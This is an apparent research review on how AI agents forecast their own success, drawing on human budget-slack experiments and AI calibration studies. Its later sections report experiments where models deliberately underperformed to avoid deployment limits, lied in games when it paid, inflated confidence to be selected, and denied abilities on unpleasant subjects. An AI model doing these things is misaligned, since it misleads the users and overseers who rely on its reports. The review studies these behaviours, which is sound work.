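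Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) had participants act as subordinates who carried out a production task and helped to set their own budgets. Some worked under a truth-inducing pay scheme, which rewarded accurate budgets, and others under a scheme that rewarded slack, measured as expected performance minus the budget. In some conditions the superior knew what the subordinate could do, and in others only the subordinate knew. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when only the subordinate knew, but did not differ significantly between the schemes when the superior also knew. The effect of the pay scheme on performance also depended on whether the superior knew.

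This result supports the theory behind schemes like the Soviet one, at least in the short run. It also suggests that such schemes matter most when the person setting the target has no other way to judge what is achievable, as was true of Ofgem for many of its costs.

A superior can also limit slack by refusing a low budget. In an experiment by Schatzberg and Stevens, 96 MBA students took turns as producers and managers over at least 40 periods. Each period, the producer submitted a production budget and secretly chose how hard to work. High effort cost the producer 20 cents and gave a two-thirds chance of producing ten units and a one-third chance of four. Low effort cost 5 cents and reversed these odds. A producer who met the budget earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above it.

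A selfish producer would set the budget at zero and choose low effort. That earns 85 cents on average after the cost of effort, compared with 80 cents for high effort with the same budget. Some managers had to accept whatever budget the producer submitted, while others could reject it. The power to reject cut slack by about half.

Managers with that power did not try to eliminate slack. Those who allowed more of it expected more effort from their producers in return, and on average they got it. This exchange of slack for effort raised the managers' expected pay without lowering the producers'. It was stronger when the same pairs stayed together, because a manager could build a reputation for generosity.

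When managers could not reject budgets, producers learned to pad them over time. Schatzberg and Stevens suggest that participants came to regard padding as normal after seeing padded budgets while playing the manager. Participants who said they cared about ethics were less likely to choose low effort, but they padded their budgets as much as others did. This is weak evidence about motives because the questionnaire had one question about ethics and one about fairness.

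People are also more honest than they would be if they only maximized their pay. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues (2001), managers who knew their production costs asked headquarters for money to cover them and kept whatever they didn't need. Headquarters approved every request within the possible range and never learned the true cost. Many managers still asked for less than the maximum.

Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, used a similar set-up to test what weakens this honesty. Each manager had an assistant who took no part in the decision. Managers reported less honestly when they shared the surplus with the assistant than when they kept it all, which fits the idea that people find a lie easier to justify if it helps someone else. It made no difference whether the assistant knew about the lie. In a further experiment, managers who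 shared the surplus were more honest when they learned that their assistant preferred a truthful report than when they learned that the assistant preferred more money or when the assistant had expressed no preference.

The units of a budget request, and how directly people gain from inflating it, can affect how honestly they report. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Kuang and Liu (2019) had some participants request funding in money and others in physical units of equal value. Some received the gain from an inflated request directly and others only after an intermediate step, but the size of the gain was the same in every condition. When the gain was direct, participants who reported in money were less honest than those who reported in physical units. Participants who reported in physical units were less honest when the gain was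 indirect. The two effects did not add together when participants reported in money and gained indirectly.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Weitzman's formula applies to any forecaster that maximises its average bonus. An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning may meet this condition better than a Soviet manager does, because such an agent normally has no reason to be risk-averse. The formula's rates determine which quantile the agent learns to report.

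However, the formula suits forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of tasks solved out of 100, and can't elicit the probability of success on a single task. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an agent with probability *p* of success changes its expected pay by *p*(β − α) − (1 − *p*)(γ − β) for each unit it adds to its forecast *r*. This amount doesn't depend on *r*, so the best forecast is always 0% or 100%. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 5, the cutoff is 75%, so an agent with an 80% chance should report 100% and one with a 70% chance should report 0%. A developer who wants the probability needs a proper scoring rule.

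The formula also removes one motive for deliberate underperformance. As long as α is positive, each solved task raises the agent's bonus, so failing on purpose to match a low target lowers its bonus for that batch. This protection can disappear if the developer uses each result to set the next provisional target. Holding back then makes later targets easier, which can benefit the agent, as it did the manager, if training rewards it over several batches, but not if each update counts only the current batch.

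Developers of AI agents face Ofgem's difficulty too. A developer may compare an agent's forecast with an independent estimate of how hard the task is, but if that estimate relies on the agent's own description, the agent can influence both figures. Past results on similar tasks are harder to influence, much like the spending records that Ofgem now favours. For many tasks, an evaluator can also rerun the same work, which no regulator can do with a gas network.

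Other findings depend on human traits. People tire, so they have a reason to limit their effort even if nobody charges them for it. An agent has a similar reason only if its reward includes a penalty for effort, such as one for tokens or running time. The managers who asked for less than the maximum gave up money to be honest. A system that only maximised reward would have taken all of it, regardless of whether it shared the surplus or requested funds in physical units. A language model may have learned some of these human patterns from text, or developers may have trained it to be honest, but the experiments on people can't show how strongly either would influence its forecasts.

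Reciprocity is the riskiest of these findings to rely on. The MBA students who received a generous budget repaid it with effort that the manager couldn't see and that cost them 15 cents a period, although nothing in the pay formula rewarded them for doing so. A developer who accepts padded forecasts from an agent therefore can't count on the agent to return the favour.

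## Do current AI agents understate or overstate their chances?

Most published tests of self-forecasts don't reward the agent for its forecast, so they show how agents forecast without incentives. In most of these tests, the forecasts are too high, often by 20 percentage points or more. However, some recent models understate their chances on some kinds of task.

### How to test a self-forecast

The evaluator asks the agent for its chance of success on each of many tasks, has it attempt the tasks in separate sessions, and compares the forecasts with the results.

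A question asking an agent to forecast its success should specify what counts as success and how many attempts the agent gets. In an October 2026 study of command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B 32 times on each of 100 tasks. The model succeeded in 42% of its attempts and solved 85% of the tasks at least once. Its average forecast was about 80%, nearly double its success rate per attempt but close to the share of tasks it solved at least once. There is no evidence that the model was forecasting its chance of solving a task within 32 attempts, but an evaluator who doesn't specify the number of attempts can't rule it out.

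The agent must also not solve the task while it forecasts. A reasoning model can work through a short task in its hidden reasoning before it answers, and it would then be reporting on work it had already done. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off when they asked for forecasts on short coding tasks. The forecast and the attempt also need separate sessions, because an agent that can see its forecast while it works could adjust its effort to match.

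A single attempt shows only success or failure, so checking an agent's forecast for one task takes repeated runs. If the agent solves a task 80% of the time, 32 attempts will usually measure that rate to within about 14 points. Checking the average forecast across many tasks takes fewer runs per task, because chance variation partly cancels out. If an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and succeeds on about 30, that measures its overall success rate to within about nine points.

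The simplest comparison is the average forecast minus the success rate, which is positive for overstatement and negative for understatement. Many papers also report expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bands and averages the absolute gap between forecast and success rate across the bands. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measure can't show whether forecasts are too high or too low.

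### Forecasts before the work starts

In the first of three experiments published in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in a single attempt. The models wrote the code separately, after giving their estimates. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overstated its success rate, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. More capable Claude models overstated less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

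The prompt in this experiment included a warning that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake", which gave the models a reason to forecast low. Their forecasts were still too high. The experiment had no neutral version of the prompt, so it is unknown whether the warning lowered the forecasts.

Suvarna and colleagues tested one strong model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on an easier and a harder set of command-line tasks. Each forecast in the table is the sum of the success rate and the overstatement that they report.

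| Model | Easier set: forecast | Success | Overstated by | Harder set: forecast | Success | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

On the easier set, the three models' forecasts lie within nine points of each other, while their success rates differ by up to 31 points. The small models are more overconfident mainly because they fail more often and their forecasts hardly reflect it. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work, succeeds 13 points more often than the original on the easier set but forecasts slightly lower. On the harder set, all three models' forecasts fall, but by less than their success rates.

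The gap was much wider in mathematical research. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave its forecasts on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or had flawed statements. On the other 87, the model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

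The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the ranking to decide where to spend computing time, while ignoring the percentages.

Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap. Even if a forecaster guesses too low as often as too high, the problems it rates most highly will include more that it overrated than underrated. The model's list also left out any problem it rated below 50%, where understatement would be easiest to find. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that pick their own projects.

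### Nine contracts in a row

An agent that overrates itself might correct its forecasts after a few failures. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, using the $1 contracts described earlier. Each model received nine offers in a row and forecast its chance of success on each before accepting or declining. Earlier offers, code and results stayed in view, and the instructions told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

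The researchers built the offers from 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so exactly half the offers were for solvable tasks. For the two models released later, they replaced tasks that didn't fit this pattern. On average, a model that accepted every offer would make no profit, and one that predicted its results perfectly would make 50 cents per offer.

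Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, mostly by accepting less work, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly.

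The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cutoff such that the model accepted a contract if its forecast chance of success was above the cutoff and declined it otherwise. Such cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The poor results came from the forecasts. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success but believes it has an 80% chance. It expects to earn 60 cents on a contract, so it accepts, and it loses 20 cents on average.

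The cutoffs also suggested that every model was risk-averse, since each turned down contracts that were profitable according to its own forecasts. This assumes that the forecasts matched the models' actual estimates. A model that reported a 70% chance of success when its actual estimate was 50% would turn down the same contracts without being risk-averse. Part of the overconfidence would then be in the reported forecasts rather than the actual estimates.

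### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked each agent for a new forecast after every tool call, such as a command to run a test or read a file. The tasks were 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and each agent could make up to 70 calls per task. The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting the same model with different reasoning settings as different models. They told the models that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their forecasts, not on whether they solved the task.

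All ten models overstated their chances, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve but also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. By the end, only four of the ten distinguished successes from failures significantly better than they had after the first call.

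Kaddour and colleagues found a different pattern in February 2026, on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the same model made the forecasts, and the table shows their averages.

| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
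| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro made the largest overstatement, forecasting a 99% chance of success before the work began. After the attempt, when the forecaster could read the finished patch, its forecast was 77%.

All three models lost confidence during the attempt, by about as much when they later succeeded as when they failed. Claude Opus 4.5's late forecast of 17% was ten points below its success rate, but this wasn't a sign that it had noticed which attempts were going wrong. The average forecast rose to 61% when the forecaster saw a finished patch.

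Asking the forecaster to look for bugs lowered the final forecasts by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was about the same for correct and incorrect patches, so the instruction made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger for incorrect patches, but the difference was not statistically significant. A change in the prompt's wording can therefore lower forecasts, much as a reward for low forecasts would.

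Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller comparison of 25 patches, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

Newer models also overrate their own finished work. *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The agents relied too much on the tests they could see. When the hidden tests were designed to differ from the visible ones, the agents anticipated only 27% of the resulting drop in score.

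*EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested eight models as agents acting in a physical setting. Before acting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Their judgements after the attempt were more accurate but also more confident, which left calibration errors of 9 to 35 points.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In these cases the model overstated its confidence, but in its answers to questions rather than in forecasts of its own success.

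### When models understate their chances

The clearest case of understatement on agent tasks is GPT-5.2 in Fradkin and Krishnan's task market, described earlier. The table compares its forecasts with those that GPT-5.2-Codex, a closely related model, made before attempting the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Fradkin and Krishnan's 93 tasks | 63% | 81% |
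| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fradkin and Krishnan's 93 tasks | 93% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 99% | 22% |

The forecasts were slightly higher on the harder tasks, even though the success rates were at least 45 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two GPT models and the questions differed, but it suggests that task difficulty can determine whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident.

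*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026) found the same effect in question answering. Averaged over all its question sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, but they were consistently underconfident on two sets they found easy. The effect arises partly because an agent's forecast can only be right or too low on a task it always solves, and can only be right or too high on a task it never solves. Researchers usually choose benchmarks that current models often fail, so their results are more likely to show overstatement.

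Claude models understate more often than others in three tests from 2026:

- In May, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models' estimates of their success with their accuracy on a standard set of tasks. The researchers derived the estimates from questions about confidence, ability and effort. Claude's were too low on all three, by 3, 8 and 17 points. Most other models' were too high.
- In July, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. It also tied for the best Brier score, so its forecasts were cautious but informative.
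- In October, *rTaste* (2026) had research agents design small experiments and forecast specified results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low, while Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave ones that were too high.

These results fit Barkan and colleagues' finding that more capable Claude models were less overconfident. But two of the tests were mainly about answers to questions, and *rTaste* was about how an experiment would turn out, not whether an agent can do a job. None of them shows why the figures were low. Training that encourages cautious language could produce this pattern without any reward for beating a forecast.

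The most extreme understatement comes from an informal arithmetic test. An independent researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to solve 12 multiplication problems, with numbers of three to 14 digits, without running code. With a plain prompt, the model put its chances at 15% for six digits, 3% for seven and below 0.5% for anything longer. It solved the first four problems and gave up on the rest. When told to attempt every problem and check each answer by a second method, it solved all 12, but still gave itself less than a 1% chance on the six hardest. This is weak evidence, because the researcher ran each version only four times and discarded the outlier.

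Under the plain prompt, the low forecasts for the long problems were correct because the model stopped trying. An evaluator who saw only those runs would conclude that the model couldn't multiply large numbers and had correctly predicted its failure. Low effort can therefore accompany a low forecast and seem to confirm it, even if nothing rewards either.

The wording of the question mattered here too. The model's estimate of its chances on nine-digit multiplication was 0.1% when the researcher asked only for an assessment, but between 15% and 25% when the researcher asked it to give its confidence and then prove it.

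### Estimates of time and cost

A long time estimate is easy to beat, just as a low forecast of success is. If agents routinely gave estimates that are easy to beat, we would expect them to overstate how long their work will take.

Models often misjudge how long a task will take them, and whether they guess too long or too short depends on the model. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models typically guessed too short, and their guesses had no significant relationship to the actual times. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

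Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (*AgentTime*, October 2026) asked three agents to estimate their running time on 222 tasks, then measured it in separate runs without a time limit. Newer agents made smaller errors in their estimates.

| Agent | Estimates that were too long | Average ratio of estimate to actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 |

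Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed. This can't fully explain newer agents' estimates. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. Both models allowed for being faster than people but underestimated how much faster they were.

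*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents systematically underestimated how many tokens they would use on a task. Tokens are the units of text that determine an agent's running cost. An agent that padded its estimates to be safe would overstate its cost as well as its time. High estimates of success, long estimates of time and low estimates of cost look more like poor self-knowledge than a consistent strategy of under-promising.

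### Why overconfidence doesn't rule out lowballing

An agent that reports a lower chance of success than it believes it has can still be overconfident. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, believes it will solve 90%, and reports 75% because it is rewarded for giving a lower figure. It has lowered its forecast by 15 points, but an evaluator who compares the forecast with the results will find the forecast 15 points too high.

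An average can also hide understatement on some tasks. For example, an agent might attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, solving 90% of the easy tasks after forecasting 70%, and 10% of the hard ones after forecasting 50%. Its forecasts would average 60% and its success rate would be 50%, so it would look overconfident by ten points even though it understated its chances by 20 points on the easy tasks. Users who mostly gave it easy tasks would see it succeed more often than it forecast.

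More importantly, hardly any of these tests gave the agent a reason to forecast low, so they can't show what it would forecast if users or developers rewarded it for beating its forecasts. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes the payoff but keeps the tasks the same. The results also can't be used to predict the effect of further training, since the outcome-minus-forecast rule would push down even an overconfident agent's forecasts.

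Overconfidence can hide lowballing by an agent that fails on purpose to match its forecast. To reach a chosen score, such an agent must know which tasks it can solve. Suppose it expects to solve 90 of 100 tasks but can solve only 60. It forecasts a score of 45, tries its best on half the tasks and deliberately fails the other half. It solves only about 30, so its forecast looks too high. Barkan and colleagues expect current models that aim for a reduced score to undershoot it by enough for evaluators to notice. They also warn that calibration could improve rapidly, which would let an agent hit its target more exactly.

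## Do AI agents shade their forecasts when it pays?

When a forecast's consequences change but the task stays the same, an agent can change the probability it states, its decision about whether to attempt the task, or how well it performs.

Suppose a coding agent gives itself an 80% chance of fixing a bug, and its user then announces a fine for failed fixes. The fine doesn't make the bug harder to fix, so an honest agent that works as before should still say 80%, though it may turn the job down. If it says 60% to excuse a failure in advance, it is shading its forecast. If the fine makes it check its work more carefully, an honest forecast should rise.

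### Higher penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave exam questions to ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models could answer or abstain, and they also stated their confidence. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty set. With a penalty of λ points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

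The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 mini's average confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. An answer with a 67% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average at a penalty of 10, while abstaining loses nothing. GPT-5 mini made the best choice for its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

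Stated confidence hardly changed either. On this exam, every model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within two percentage points of its average across all penalties. Wang and colleagues describe this as a second failure in their abstract but as a desirable property in their appendix. It is desirable in a forecast, because a penalty for wrong answers doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. Only the decision to answer should have changed. The models also gained nothing by stating a lower figure, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would understate their confidence if they had something to gain.

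However, a model's stated confidence may reflect more than its estimate of the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In the model Gemma 4, changing the internal activity linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. The flat confidence that Wang and colleagues saw might therefore reflect a fixed readiness to answer rather than an estimate that resists incentives. Kumaran's results concern answers to questions, but if forecasts of longer tasks work the same way, pushing an agent's forecasts down might also make it give up more often.

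### Points for "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a stronger response by rewarding models for abstaining. They gave GPT-5 mini, one of the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, 14,267 factual questions, many of them on obscure subjects. They told the model the points in the prompt and asked for its confidence. The table's fourth column shows the probability of being right above which answering earns more, on average, than abstaining. The first row counts an unannounced reward as zero.

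| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | none announced | 50% | 84.8% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 68.9% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69.4% |

Announcing a reward of 0.4 for "I don't know" cut the share of questions the model answered by 16 percentage points. Then raising the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all its answers, but it had no real effect. Penalties therefore had little effect in both experiments. The results differ because abstaining earned no reward in Wang and colleagues' version, so the only way to make it more attractive was to raise the penalty. Zong and colleagues also asked for a best guess after each "I don't know", so the model could abstain and still offer the user something.

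GPT-5 mini doesn't seem to have calculated which choice would earn the most points. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the share of questions it answered by only four percentage points. When "I don't know" earned 40 points, answering could never be worthwhile, yet the error rates that Zong and colleagues report imply that the model still answered about 43% of the questions. Wording mattered almost as much as points. With the reward at 0.4, adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, cut the share answered from 68.9% to 56.4%. The model may have been responding partly to the message that abstaining was acceptable.

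Its stated confidence was about as accurate with the 0.4 reward as without it, with a Brier score of 0.193 over all questions in both cases. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the points didn't depend on stated confidence. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models' decisions did follow their forecasts, but the stakes were always $1 each way, so we can't tell from it whether the models would have changed their cutoff for different stakes.

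### When the forecast itself pays

Agents' stated confidence changes much more when something depends on it. Zhou and colleagues found that it rose by about 22 percentage points when it decided which agents were selected, enough to take 95.8% of eligible agents past the cutoff. Adding a Brier penalty for inaccuracy reduced the average rise to 7 points, but 51.6% still passed the cutoff. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

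In a second test, the agents could see the average payoff of each possible report before choosing one. When both the selection benefit and the Brier penalty applied, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues then cancelled the selection benefit, as Boutilier had proposed for human forecasters, and the share fell to 2.1%. The average distance between an agent's report and its original estimate fell from 32.5 percentage points to 0.7. The agents almost stopped exaggerating once honest reports had the highest payoff. This makes it more plausible that they would also report a low figure if they could see that it had the highest payoff, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

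Arghal and colleagues told the agent its chance of success, so there was no doubt about what it believed. The model, gpt-oss-120b, earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. It claimed an 85% chance on 56% of the tasks for which its real chance was 15%. It did the reverse, claiming 15% when the real chance was 85%, on under 2% of tasks. A low report usually loses the fee, so the rarity of low reports doesn't show that the model is reluctant to understate its chances.

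The model also exaggerated less than would have been best for it. In situations where an agent should, in theory, always claim a high chance of success, it did so on about 72% of hard tasks. It expected the user to accept a high report only 68% of the time, when she always would. It chose the report it predicted would earn more 95% of the time, so it fell short mostly because it predicted the user's behavior poorly. A more capable agent might not have this problem.

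This experiment partly measured how well the model follows instructions, because the prompt called it "strategic" and told it to maximise its payoff. When the same model answered real mathematics questions, playing the game widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 9.6 to 19.2 points. The model may have inflated its confidence, answered less accurately while also thinking about the game, or both.

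### Lying without instructions

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight older models in a two-player game without telling them to be strategic. One player wins if both choose the same option, and the other wins if they choose differently. The model picked an option, then sent its opponent a message. The table shows how many times in 144 rounds some of the models misstated their choice.

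| Model | Lying could help | All payoffs zero | Opponent had already chosen | Told that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 32 | 25 | 58 |

Five of the eight models lied significantly more when a lie could help than when all payoffs were zero or the opponent had already chosen. Payoffs can therefore affect what a model tells others even if nobody suggests deception. But the models knew exactly which option they had picked, whereas an agent knows its chances of success only roughly. The experiment can't show whether models would treat understating those chances by ten points as lying. The reminder that lying is wrong might have less effect if an agent could present its low estimate as caution.

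### Changed performance and claims of inability

Stated consequences can also change how well a model performs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A student project, *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found accuracy of 18–24% when the stated consequences involved limits on the model's autonomy or abilities, and 96–97% when they involved improvements to its abilities. The effect was weaker and less consistent without goal-directed reasoning. These experiments show that some models will miss a target on purpose, but they don't show whether a model would choose a low target, because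 neither experiment let the model set its own.

Models also misstate their abilities when no payoff is involved. In *Won't vs. Can't*, Anthropic asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether, morality aside, it was "physically" able to draw various things with text characters. The model said it could draw a cat, a mango and two friends, but denied being able to draw anything when the subject was a bomb, death or bullying. In about three quarters of the pairs Anthropic tried, each with one pleasant and one unpleasant subject, the model said it could draw only the pleasant one, and the reverse never happened.

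Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly when Anthropic asked it to search for popular software projects. It had no internet access, but it offered results from memory for "delicious fish" and said it couldn't search for "rotten fish". Both replies are defensible, because "search" can mean recalling from memory or looking online, and the model used the narrower meaning for the less pleasant subject.

These examples show that a model's statement about its ability can depend on something else. They don't show that it depends on a reward. Anthropic selected the examples and makes no claim about how common the behaviour is. The models also gave yes-or-no answers, not probabilities. If agents forecast in the same way, a very low forecast for an unpleasant task may be a disguised refusal, and removing the reward for low forecasts wouldn't correct it.

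### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an agent is told it will be judged by whether it beats its own forecast. The closest evidence is that some models change a stated probability when an announced payoff depends on it, so some would probably lower it if a lower figure earned more. The size of the effect is unknown, as is whether it would outweigh the overconfidence that most agents start with.

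The upward shifts aren't a reliable guide to how large a downward shift would be. Claiming to be good at a task in order to get it is familiar from human writing, and the models already tended to forecast high. A low forecast before a task runs against that tendency, though it fits the cautious tone that developers encourage. A model might therefore respond more weakly or more strongly to a reward for understatement than to one for exaggeration.

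Present models may be too insensitive to payoffs to understate their chances by much. GPT-5 mini ignored a hundredfold increase in a penalty, and gpt-oss-120b misjudged the user whose reaction determined its reward. An agent that can't work out when to abstain may not realize that forecasting 50% makes an 80% success rate look impressive. But the clearest insensitivity comes from experiments where payoffs depended on answers, and models responded readily when payoffs depended on the forecast. An incentive to beat one's own forecast is also simpler than a penalty that requires a new cutoff for abstaining. Most of these models were small or already old by late 2026, so stronger agents may respond more.

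### What training could teach anyway

An agent that ignores a payoff described in its prompt can still learn to understate its chances of success if developers train it on that payoff. Suppose a model says "90%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "50%" in the other, however its user describes the rewards. An experiment that varied only the prompt would find no effect. But if developers train the model in groups of eight attempts, with a reward of outcome minus forecast, about one group in thirteen will contain at least one "50%". That attempt will score 0.4 higher on average than those that say "90%". Training then makes "50%" more common, which it could not do if the model always said "90%".

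The small models that learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence show that a reward formula can change stated confidence in this way. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that a model deliberately underperformed on 43% of questions when a note said that a high score would be treated as a sign of danger, and on 96% after further training taught it that high scores would be penalised. The training didn't directly reward low scores, and the study measured performance rather than forecasts. Even so, the result shows that a model may respond much more strongly after training than it does to a prompt.

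However, an agent may encounter the incentive only after training, when a user announces a bonus for exceeding expectations. Whether it understates its chances then depends on how it responds to the prompt, unless the developer later trains the model on that user's ratings.

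## How can agents be trained to forecast honestly?

Reinforcement learning lowers an agent's forecasts when lower forecasts earn more reward. It can also make forecasts accurate if developers reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule. In much of this work, a model answers a single question and states its confidence, and a program checks the answer. Training an agent to forecast is harder because the outcome may be dozens of steps away.

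### One result labels every step

Suppose the coding agent spends 30 steps on a bug and fixes it. Because each forecast is about the whole attempt, the developer labels all 30 steps "success" and scores every forecast against that label.

A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast on average because, among many attempts that reach a similar point, the share labelled "success" approaches the true chance of success from there. A single label can still mislead, since the agent may be right to give itself a 30% chance after four steps and then succeed through a lucky guess.

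Long attempts also get more labels than short ones. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the untrained agent in Hathidara's experiment succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. If every failed attempt ran to the 30-step limit, the successful ones took about seven steps on average.

### Scoring forecasts against the final outcome

In October 2026 Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to state at every step its chance of completing the whole task. In the online runs, the agent learned from its own attempts:

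1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step it chooses an action and then states a forecast *r*.
2. When an attempt ends, each of its steps receives the result *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. A formula scores each step's forecast against *y*.
4. The algorithm takes the attempt's result minus the group's success rate, and adds the step's score minus the group's average score.
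5. Training makes actions and forecasts with a positive total more likely, and those with a negative total less likely.

In one version, the score in step 3 is

[1 − (*r* − *y*)²] + 0.1 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.2*f*,

where *f* is 1 if the agent states its forecast in the required format and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets is the Brier loss turned into a reward, so on its own it favours an honest forecast.

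Hathidara added the middle part, which is largest at a forecast of 50%, to stop forecasts from collapsing to 0% or 100%. It also shifts the agent's best forecast from its true chance of success, *p*, to (*p* + 0.2)/1.4. An agent with an 80% chance of success does best by stating 71%, and one with a 5.7% chance does best by stating 18%.

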